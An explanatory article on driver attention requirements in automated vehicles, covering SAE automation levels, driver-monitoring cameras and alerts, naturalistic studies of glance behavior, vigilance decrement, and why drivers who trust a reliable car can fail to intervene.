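# Driver attention requirements in automated vehicles and their effect on safety

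## What is required of the driver, and how does the car check it?

A driver attention requirement is a rule that the person in the driver's seat must watch the road while the car drives itself. The rule may come from traffic law, the owner's manual, or the car's software, which can sound a warning or stop running when the driver looks away. It exists because most cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves still miss some hazards, and their makers rely on the driver to catch them.

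In 2006, Toyota introduced a driver-monitoring camera on a Lexus sedan. If there was danger ahead and the driver was facing elsewhere, the car flashed a light, sounded a tone and then briefly braked. In 2017, General Motors used such a camera in Super Cruise, which let Cadillac drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways as long as they kept watching the road. Other carmakers have since sold similar systems. Researchers know a good deal about where drivers look while using these systems, but much less about how many crashes are prevented by keeping drivers' eyes on the road.

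### Who watches, and who acts

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The three levels that matter here differ in who must watch the road and who must act when something goes wrong.

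In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does everything else, including spotting hazards, responding to them, and noticing when the system makes a mistake. The car may give no warning before the driver has to brake.

In conditional automation (Level 3), the car also monitors the road, but only in set conditions. SAE International gives the example of a system for traffic jams on freeways. When the car reaches the limit of those conditions, or a part fails, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. The person need not watch the road but must stay "receptive" to the request. SAE illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it.

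In driverless operation (Level 4), everyone aboard is a passenger. The car handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on.

| Class | Who watches the road | Who acts when something goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | Driver | Driver, with or without a warning | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise |
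| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Car | Driver, after a takeover request or an obvious fault such as a burst tire | A traffic-jam system for freeways |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | Car | Car | Waymo's robotaxis |

A system's place in the table depends on this division of labor, not on how capable the car seems on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lanes, makes turns and handles city streets. An Uber driver in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) estimated that he relied on it about 95% of the time. It is still partial automation because the driver must monitor the road. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that this requirement remained in late November 2026, when Tesla was rolling out a new version. Waymo's cars run without human drivers inside mapped areas.

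Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving system after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers. In October 2026 it dropped the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe, where it now sells the system as Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) attributes that change to German objections.

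SAE's levels describe the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one maker's cars can fall into different classes. Tesla runs a Robotaxi service in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones and on low-speed routes. The service operates unsupervised in some places, but in the San Francisco Bay Area every car carries a safety driver, a person employed to supervise it. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla aims to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only where the Robotaxi service already operates.

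An SAE level defines a person's role, regardless of how well they perform it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". The car therefore needs some measurement to determine whether the person is watching the road.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

The oldest method measures contact with the steering wheel. A torque sensor detects the slight twisting force of a hand on the rim, while a touch sensor detects the hand itself. Either can enforce a hands-on requirement, but neither shows much about where the driver is looking, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A torque sensor may also miss an attentive driver who is holding the wheel lightly on a straight road.

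A camera measures the driver's attention more directly. It usually sits on the steering column or dashboard and uses infrared light, which people cannot see, so it works at night without dazzling anyone. Software finds the face in the image and estimates which way the head is turned and, if the eyes are visible, which way they point. It then compares that direction with a model of the cabin to work out roughly where the driver is looking.

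*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes Ford's system in detail. Ford divides the driver's surroundings into zones such as the windshield, the instrument cluster, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. The system counts drivers as attentive only when they are looking at the windshield zone. Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness.

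BlueCruise also has both hands-on and eyes-on requirements. Drivers must watch the road just as closely in both of its modes, but must keep their hands on the wheel in only one. In the hands-required mode, which Ford does not restrict to particular kinds of road, the car checks steering torque and gaze. In the hands-free mode, which runs only on certain mapped highways, it checks only gaze.

Tesla has moved in the same direction. Early versions of its system required periodic steering input. A 2024 software release made the cabin camera the main check, but the release notes, preserved in Tessie's *Version 2024.9.5*, still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla's manual page for the system, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, gave the same instruction in April 2025. By May 2026 Tesla had replaced that sentence with a requirement to remain attentive and be ready to take over at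 all times. Because the check changed before the written rule did, a date given for when "the requirement changed" may refer to either, which matters when comparing crash figures from before and after.

When the monitoring system detects signs of inattention, the car alerts the driver, and the alerts escalate if the driver doesn't respond. A typical sequence starts with a message on the display, adds a chime, and then moves to a continuous sound and a vibration. Ford's sequence begins after the driver looks away for five seconds and ends with the car braking to a crawl or a full stop.

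That final stop resembles what a driverless car does when it gets into difficulty, but it is triggered by an unresponsive driver. If the driver keeps passing the camera's attention checks and the system has failed to detect a stalled truck, no alert sounds and the car keeps driving toward the truck.

Some makers also penalize misuse. Under Tesla's 2024 terms, a driver received a "strikeout" for improper use, and accumulated strikeouts led to a lockout of about a week. Each seven days without a new strikeout erased one from the record. The threat of a lockout is supposed to influence how the driver behaves on later trips, whereas an alert responds to where the driver is looking at that moment.

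### Why gaze is only a proxy

Attention, for a driver, means taking in and processing the information that the situation requires. Gaze is where the eyes point, and *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why it doesn't always match attention. Drivers pick up a lot through peripheral vision, which no instrument can measure in real traffic. They also sometimes fail to process things they look at directly, which researchers call "looked but failed to see". And a recorded glance doesn't show why the driver looked or whether they took in enough information.

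Simple software wrongly logs an off-road glance when a driver looks left to follow a left-hand bend. It also logs drivers as attentive when they are staring through the windshield but thinking about work.

Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström of Sweden's national road and transport research institute have proposed a different standard, the theory of minimum required attention. It considers a driver attentive if they take in enough of the information the situation demands, regardless of where else they look.

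A driver who intends to go straight across a main road at an intersection must check for traffic from the right and the left, on the part of the approach that gives a good view of both. If the driver glances right and happens to look at a cyclist riding away, software that codes direction records "right" or "away from forward". An analyst who codes targets records "bicyclist", although the cyclist has no bearing on the crossing. The purpose of the glance was to check for traffic from the right, and it achieved that even if the road was empty, because the absence of cars is also information. The driver must still look left. Most camera systems would classify a driver who looked steadily ahead through the whole maneuver as attentive, even though that driver had made neither of the required checks.

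The theory also allows for spare capacity. On a clear, straight road, a driver who has sampled everything relevant can glance at the radio without being inattentive. Similarly, under SAE's definitions, monitoring the driving environment does not necessarily mean keeping one's eyes on the road continuously.

It is hard to establish how much spare capacity a driver has. Researchers can estimate it through visual occlusion, in which they block the driver's view and measure how long the driver will go without seeing. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* reports large differences between people and between similar scenarios, with no objective benchmark for how much attention is enough. Any fixed limit on looking away, whether two seconds or five, will be too strict at some moments and too lax at others.

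*Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* describes an attempt to turn the theory into software. The algorithm, by Ahlström and colleagues, keeps a separate buffer for each place a driver should check, such as the road ahead, the mirrors and the side windows. Each buffer fills when the driver looks at that place and drains when the driver looks elsewhere. The algorithm requires more attention to the mirrors at an on-ramp and less to the speedometer at low speed. If any buffer empties, it classes the driver as inattentive.

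This theory describes attention better than "eyes forward" does, but it is not yet a complete way to measure it. It identifies where drivers must get information, but not how much they need to sample or whether peripheral vision is enough. Classifying glances by purpose still requires a human analyst who knows the traffic rules and the driver's intended route. Partial automation makes this harder because the car carries out the maneuver, and the driver has to monitor both the car and the road.

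### From a rule to a crash that does not happen

An attention requirement can prevent a crash only if several conditions are met. The car must measure a signal that shows whether the driver is obeying the requirement, and that signal must correspond to real attention. The attentive driver must then detect the hazard and respond correctly and in time. Evidence that one condition is met does not prove that the next one is. For example, an experiment may show that alerts bring drivers' eyes back to the road without establishing whether those drivers would brake sooner.

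In September 2026, a US congressman asked the federal road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after footage emerged of 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos cannot show how common this is, but they give reason to doubt that a written rule and a camera are enough to ensure that a driver is even awake.

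Failures can also occur late, after every earlier step has gone right. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and exposed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, so a gaze camera would not have detected a problem. The researchers believe these drivers did not understand that they had to act. Because the obstacles were staged on a closed track, the experiments do not show how often this happens on public roads.

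Timing can be written down simply. Suppose a hazard comes into view *T* seconds before impact. The driver avoids it only if

*g* + *d* + *m* < *T*

where *g* is whatever remains of an off-road glance, *d* is the time needed to recognize the danger and decide what to do, and *m* is the time the braking or swerving itself takes. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 meters every second, so two seconds of *g* use up more than 60 meters of road. Attention alerts work on *g*. They do little for a driver who sees the obstacle and expects the car to deal with it, which is a failure in *d*. Nor do they help much if the driver is slow to react for other reasons. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed about Tesla's marketing to older people, made this point about drivers with slower reactions, poor vision or memory problems: the limits that make the technology attractive to them also make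 them a poor backup for it.

The attention requirement makes a difference only when the car misses a hazard that the driver would also have missed without the requirement. Every step in the chain can work without the requirement being the reason a crash was avoided, because some drivers would have been watching anyway and in other cases the car would have braked by itself.

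## How much do people watch the road while the car drives?

Drivers using partial automation on highways still look at the road most of the time, but their glances away from it tend to be longer. Most of the evidence comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers put cameras in cars, let people drive as they normally would, and analyze the recordings.

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people commuting in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot, the car's partial automation system, as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their individual glances were longer, and so was the maximum total time they looked off the road within a cluster of glances. The 74% average doesn't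 show this difference, because many short looks away can add up to the same time as a few long ones.

Morando, Gershon and colleagues studied 290 times that drivers turned off Autopilot on the highway in non-emergencies (*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, 2021). While Autopilot was on, 22% of glances down or toward the center screen lasted more than two seconds, which researchers associate with a higher crash risk. Ebel, Berger and colleagues report that this share was 425% higher than in manual driving (*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, 2022), which puts the manual figure at about 4%. The average glance was only 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on.

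Drivers' glances at the road lasted about as long with Autopilot on as with it off, but with it on, drivers made fewer driving-related glances away from the road, such as mirror checks. If attention is measured only by how much drivers look ahead, a skipped mirror check would count as an improvement.

Ebel and colleagues analyzed 10,139 sessions of touchscreen use, recorded between October 2021 and January 2022 in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars driven by company employees. An eye tracker behind the steering wheel timed each glance at the screen. Under partial automation, the average glance was 20% longer than in manual driving, and the odds of at least one glance over two seconds were 3.6 times as high. In their fitted model, the share of sessions with such a glance rose from about 28% to 59%. With only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance but leaves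 the steering to the driver, the odds were 2.7 times as high as in manual driving, so much of the increase appeared even when drivers were still steering.

The odds that a session of screen use involved the map were 2.3 times as high with partial automation, while the odds for simple buttons did not change. The data cover only these sessions, so they cannot show whether automation made people use the screen more often.

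Not every study finds a longer average glance away from the road. In *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, Noble and colleagues (2021) compared how 19 drivers in Virginia behaved with their automation active and with it available but off. The drivers spent more time looking away when it was active. But Ebel and colleagues report that the average glance away from the road was not significantly longer, and that the drivers did not do more non-driving tasks. They suspect that measurement explains part of the disagreement between studies, because counting every glance away from the road mixes mirror checks with looks at a phone.

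### The Volvo trials

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, and MIT's AgeLab recorded what 29 drivers from the Boston area did with their hands and eyes over four weeks (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024, *Rinse and repeat*). Each person drove a 2017 Volvo S90 in place of their own car. It had Pilot Assist, a hands-on partial automation system that checked only for steering torque. After about 90 minutes of training, each person used the system as they liked.

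Analysts watched the video and recorded whether the driver was doing a non-driving task that takes the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. They separately recorded whether both hands were off the wheel, but did not measure gaze. They counted only driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads, which left about 139 hours and 8,600 miles.

Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A (ten people) drove before either update, group B (ten) between the two, and group C (nine) after both. The table gives the share of time each group spent on non-driving tasks.

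| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B did fewer non-driving tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but in the second two weeks they did more. In the second period, group B's odds of doing such a task were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.5). Group A's odds were 21% higher with Pilot Assist, which could be due to chance.

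Group C's drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the start. In the first two weeks, their odds of being distracted were 2.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. In the second two weeks the ratio fell to 1.3, partly because these drivers had also become more distracted when driving manually. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

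Some drivers also began letting go of the wheel. Group A had both hands off for 0.5% of Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the second two, when the odds of having both hands off were 17 times those in manual driving. Group B almost never did this. IIHS first announced group A's results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), then corrected them after finding errors in the video coding. In the correction, IIHS wrote that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning of the study. In Reagan and colleagues' later table, the 17-fold difference is from manual driving, and the difference from the first two weeks is about 10-fold.

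These ratios come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in its second two weeks, so its 24.7% is about nine minutes of video. Group A drove hands-free with Pilot Assist for less than four minutes in the same period. One or two unusual drivers could explain much of either figure.

In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS reported that all three groups did more non-driving tasks with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this was true only in the second two weeks. Over the whole month, weighting the two periods by hours driven, group A spent about 11% of Pilot Assist time on non-driving tasks, compared with 14% of manual driving time. For group B, the figures were 11% and 12%. The case that Pilot Assist made people less attentive therefore depends on the upward trend in groups A and B, and on group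 C, which supplied more than four-fifths of the Pilot Assist hours.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article about the same trials, so it adds no new drivers. It suggests that group C was distracted from the start because its members drove so much on highways, where the system performs well.

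### Did the new alerts help?

The second update made Volvo's attention alerts more prominent. Before the update, a driver who let go of the wheel for too long saw a written instruction to steer. Afterwards, the display also showed two hands on a wheel and turned from amber to red, while the car sounded increasingly urgent tones. Group C, the only group to drive with the new alerts, was also the most distracted, which might suggest that the alerts failed.

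But group C differed in several other ways. The researchers had changed their recruitment to find people who drove a lot on highways, and group C drove for about 26 hours with Pilot Assist, compared with about three hours in each of the other groups. In training, groups A and B heard mostly Volvo's scripts, which emphasized the system's limits, while group C heard more about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The first update had also kept the automated steering working in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels and some curves. Any of these differences could have made group C's drivers more relaxed. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not be sure that the software caused the differences between groups.

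The alerts also responded only to whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and most of the distraction in the table happened while the driver had at least one hand on it.

One hint that the new alerts had some effect is that group C's spells with both hands off the wheel under Pilot Assist averaged about four seconds, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its second two weeks. Volvo told the researchers it would expect this from the updates. But group B, which had the old alerts, hardly let go of the wheel at all. To isolate the effect of the new alerts, researchers would have to train similar drivers the same way and randomly assign them the old or new version.

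A hand on the wheel is also not a good guide to attention. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found no relation between whether drivers using Tesla Autopilot held the wheel and whether they looked at the road. Some drivers mostly kept their hands on the wheel, while others mostly supervised with their hands off.

### Do drivers choose easy moments to look away?

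Most of these comparisons are weak because drivers decide when to turn the automation on. If they do so mainly on quiet stretches of road, where they would also be most likely to pick up a phone while driving manually, then the quiet road rather than the automation could explain the extra distraction. Morando found in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that drivers' glances depended closely on context, including whether they were following another car and how light it was outside.

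Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, designed a study to address this problem. They lent 30 commuters in the Salt Lake City area a car with partial automation for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. They could then compare automated driving with both the stretches when drivers chose to drive manually and the whole commutes when they had to. To avoid bias, the people coding the drivers' behavior first watched the video with the automation indicator taped over.

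The objection is right that the drivers used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. They texted more with automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but the difference was not statistically significant when compared with days when automation was forbidden. The same was true of visible fatigue and of all non-driving tasks added together. Only listening to the radio was more common with automation on in both comparisons. Visual-manual phone use rose over the weeks, but the study found no sign that it rose faster with automation than without.

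This is a serious problem for the Volvo trials, which could compare Pilot Assist only with driving that people had chosen to do manually. Group A and B drivers also used Pilot Assist less in the second two weeks, so by then they may have been using it mainly on the easiest stretches. Reagan and colleagues also suggest that some people may have used the system cautiously, decided against it and stopped, which would have exaggerated the apparent change in behavior.

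Cooper and colleagues found no significant difference, but with 30 drivers they could have missed a real one. They also coded tasks rather than glances, so their data would not show if drivers texted equally often on both kinds of day but stared at the phone for longer at a time when the car was steering.

Ebel and colleagues compared glances on similar kinds of road and found that on straight roads at 50 to 100 km/h, glances at the touchscreen were 26% longer with partial automation than without. For manual driving above 100 km/h, their model gives a 25% chance of a glance over two seconds in a session on a straight road and 9% on a curve, so drivers were evidently more careful about looking away on curves. With partial automation the figures are 52% and 65%, so that extra caution had disappeared. Some combinations of speed, curvature and automation contain only 30 to 50 sessions, so the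 exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between manual and partly automated driving on fast curves was statistically significant. The model does not account for traffic.

The timing of the change also suggests that the automation itself affects where drivers look. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, observed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the owners looked down and toward the center screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The road probably didn't become much easier at that moment, although some owners may have switched Autopilot on because they already wanted to look at something.

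Drivers probably choose easier moments to look away, but they probably also look away for longer than they otherwise would. Whether the easier moments offset the longer glances depends on how much easier they are. In the timing inequality given earlier, a driver has at most *s* = *T* − *d* − *m* seconds to spare for finishing a glance before it is too late to avoid the hazard. If a hazard appears during an off-road glance of length *L* and the car misses it, the driver looks back too late only if the hazard appeared in the first *L* − *s* seconds.

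Suppose *s* is 1.5 seconds. A two-second glance then includes half a second in which a new hazard would lead to a crash, and a three-second glance includes 1.5 seconds. The glance is 50% longer, but the dangerous part is three times as long. For the risk per glance to stay the same, hazards would have to be a third as common at the moments drivers chose for the longer glances. A small rise in the average glance length therefore matters less than a large rise in the number of very long glances.

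Earlier research cited by Reagan and colleagues found that drivers tend to look away from the road when they detect no threat, but the longer they look away, the more likely a threat is to emerge without their noticing.

### Drivers asleep at the wheel

None of these studies followed people using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and only one of the 30 drivers in Cooper and colleagues' study had a car with a hands-free system. Some recent evidence about Tesla drivers comes from online videos. In 2026 NBC News identified 43 such videos, including 17 from that year, and the videos prompted the congressman's letter to regulators.

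News accounts differ on what the 43 videos show. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes all of them as "appearing to show individuals asleep" in moving Teslas. Popa describes the drivers as "asleep or otherwise distracted", under a headline that describes them all as asleep. Fewer than 43 drivers may therefore have been asleep.

The videos are good evidence that some people sleep or stop paying attention while their cars drive. One owner told NBC News that he sleeps while the system is running and that, as it has improved, "the taboo has fallen away". According to Popa, owners have defeated the car's monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. But nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed or how much driving the clips came from.

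They also provide no comparison with manual driving. Cooper and colleagues point out about similar footage that the same person might have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and run off the road, in which case the automation prevented a crash. But automation does not always prevent one. In October 2026 the California Highway Patrol released dashcam video of a Tesla hitting one of its patrol cars in a crash that injured two people (Viviani, 2026, *Dashcam*). The 22-year-old driver told authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

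In the online survey reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 62% of respondents said they always monitored the road during partly automated driving, compared with 79% during manual driving. Seven people, about 1%, said they slept at least occasionally while the automation was on. However, the average answer about sleeping during manual driving was also slightly above "never", so some respondents may have misread the question or answered carelessly. Even a few such answers would distort a figure as small as 1%.

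## Why is it hard to supervise a car that rarely fails?

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, even when they are awake, willing and free of distractions. The Royal Air Force had this problem during the Second World War, when radar operators hunting submarines missed more targets later in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory test to study the decline.

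Mackworth described a test of attention in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, servicemen watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. About 12 times in each half hour the pointer took a double step, and the man watching had to press a key. The men missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

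Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. In later tests, men who were told each time whether they had caught the signal did too. A driver on a long highway trip usually gets no such feedback. A driver who fails to notice a slowing truck never learns of the lapse if the car brakes by itself.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, turned this into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they still rely on that operator to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't. People are bad at this kind of checking, for the reason Mackworth found. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator gets less practice as the automation improves. The operator needs those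 skills most at the moment of takeover, because something has already gone wrong.

A meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work, cited in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, supports much of Bainbridge's argument. More automation improved routine performance, but operators knew less about what was going on and had more trouble recovering when something failed. The driving experiments mostly test the part about monitoring, because half an hour in an automated car is too short for driving skills to fade.

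### Steady performance and overreliance

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who, unlike Mackworth's men, had a machine to rely on. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

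After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than people whose automation varied in reliability. They had become overreliant and stopped checking a system that still needed it. A car that drives smoothly for months is closer to the constant condition.

When people had no steering or fuel management to do and only had to monitor, they caught the automation's misses very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. That seems encouraging for partial automation, which also takes away the steering, but studies of texting and touchscreen use on real roads indicate that drivers don't necessarily leave the freed time empty. The result also depends on how easy the failures are to see. Mackworth's men also had only one task, and their performance still declined.

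Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency about automation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### The vigilance decrement at the wheel

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton of Texas Tech University looked for Mackworth's effect in a simulated automated car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants spent 40 minutes watching for roadway hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they detected. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they caught 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. Although the car did all the driving, they also rated the work as demanding and stressful.

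The same team then tested 60 students on a version designed to find out why. The simulated car drove itself along a straight, foggy road. Every two or four seconds it passed a car stopped at an intersection, which was visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 of the stopped cars stuck out 38 cm into the lane, and students had to press a button when they saw one.

Detection fell again, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second ten. False alarms fell too, so the students had partly become more reluctant to press the button. But their ability to tell a dangerous car from a safe one had also declined when the researchers measured it separately from this reluctance.

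The vigilance decrement has two competing explanations. People may get bored and stop paying attention, in which case giving the driver more to do might help. Or sustained watching may exhaust them, in which case they need breaks or an easier task. The students did worse when cars came more often or on an unpredictable side, which supports the exhaustion explanation. But if exhaustion were the only cause, the harder versions should also have produced a steeper decline over time. The decline looked steeper in the hardest version (about 20%, against 6% in the easiest), though the interaction between difficulty and time was not statistically significant.

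These percentages don't apply to highway driving. In the faster version, a dangerous car appeared every 38 seconds on average, far more often than a driver is likely to need to intervene in a production car. Real hazards also tend to stay in view for longer than a third of a second, and the driver has to brake or steer rather than press a button. Cabrall (2016) reviewed the experiments on driving vigilance and found little overlap between their tasks and the classic vigilance decrement that researchers often cite.

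Later studies found that drivers' vigilance declines more during automated driving than during manual driving. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) reported this in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested it on real roads in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. Drivers had to respond to signals over eight consecutive periods, and their responses got worse over time in both manual and partially automated driving, but more so with partial automation.

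However, responding to a signal is not the same as spotting a hazard, and slower responses can be interpreted in more than one way. Researchers usually take them to mean that the driver's mind is busier. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe an earlier study whose researchers took poorer performance under partial automation to mean that it was less busy.

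Other studies on real roads find no difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Driver arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation*, found none on any of five measures. McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *This is your brain on autopilot*, recorded the brain activity of 71 people driving four production cars on two interstates near Salt Lake City. According to Vasta and Biondi, this study also found no change in mental workload.

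Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads. On average, mental workload did not differ significantly between manual and partially automated driving, but with partial automation people were more likely to look away from the road and do non-driving tasks. Perhaps drivers put the effort the car saves them into other tasks, which would keep their total workload about the same. If so, studies that measure only workload would miss the shift of attention away from the road, which is the change that matters for supervision.

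Drivers' attention also depends on how long they have had the system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), a research charity set up by the American motoring clubs, reported an experiment in which drivers may at first have paid more attention to their surroundings with partial automation than without it. After six weeks, their attention with the automation on had fallen significantly, at least on easier roads. This fits the Volvo trials, in which two groups became more distracted after the first two weeks. People may therefore be at their most careful in studies that put them in an unfamiliar car for an hour.

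### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it anyway

Better watching might prevent all of the failures described so far, because drivers can look back at the road after looking away and rest when they tire. The test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* matter more because some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, which shows that watching doesn't guarantee a response.

Trent Victor and colleagues, most of them at Volvo, recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that followed another car around a track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. When the car in front swerved around an obstacle, the driver behind had about three seconds to avoid hitting it. Drivers could also briefly see the obstacle earlier, as they came through a curve.

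In the first experiment, a baseline, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders, and the car braked by itself for the obstacle. More than a third of the drivers looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at some point. The longest spell lasted almost 40 seconds, while the driver gazed at the center of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared, and afterwards pressed the accelerator when asked to press the brake.

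In the second and third experiments, the car did not brake, and the researchers also tried to keep drivers attentive and teach them the system's limits. All 76 drivers got a warning if they looked away for too long, and their eyes were on the road 93% of the time during the approach to the obstacle, compared with 76% in the baseline. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about the system's limits, and five of them (31%) hit the obstacle. The other 60 took a half-hour class that covered objects the car could not detect and included a video of such a case. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 hit the obstacle, as did seven of the other 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

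*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time each driver's actions. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier.

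After the event, the researchers asked each driver how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed, nor did any of the four in between. The high-trust and low-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, that difference is about 16 meters of road. Both groups had noticed something, so the high-trust drivers' delay was in deciding to act, the *d* in the timing inequality.

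The drivers' accounts fit this. One driver who hit the garbage bag was about to steer but thought the car would go around it. Others said the car had felt stable and had always braked correctly for the vehicle in front.

Drivers easily come to trust a car that rarely fails, but their own experience is weak evidence that it is safe. If a car fails at random, λ times per mile on average, the chance that it goes *n* miles without failing is e^(−λ*n*). That chance is still 5% when λ is about 3/*n*, so a driver with 10,000 trouble-free miles can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that the car fails about once every 3,300 miles. Human drivers in Sweden have one crash with a severe or fatal injury about every 24 million miles, and no private owner can drive far enough to learn whether a car matches that rate.

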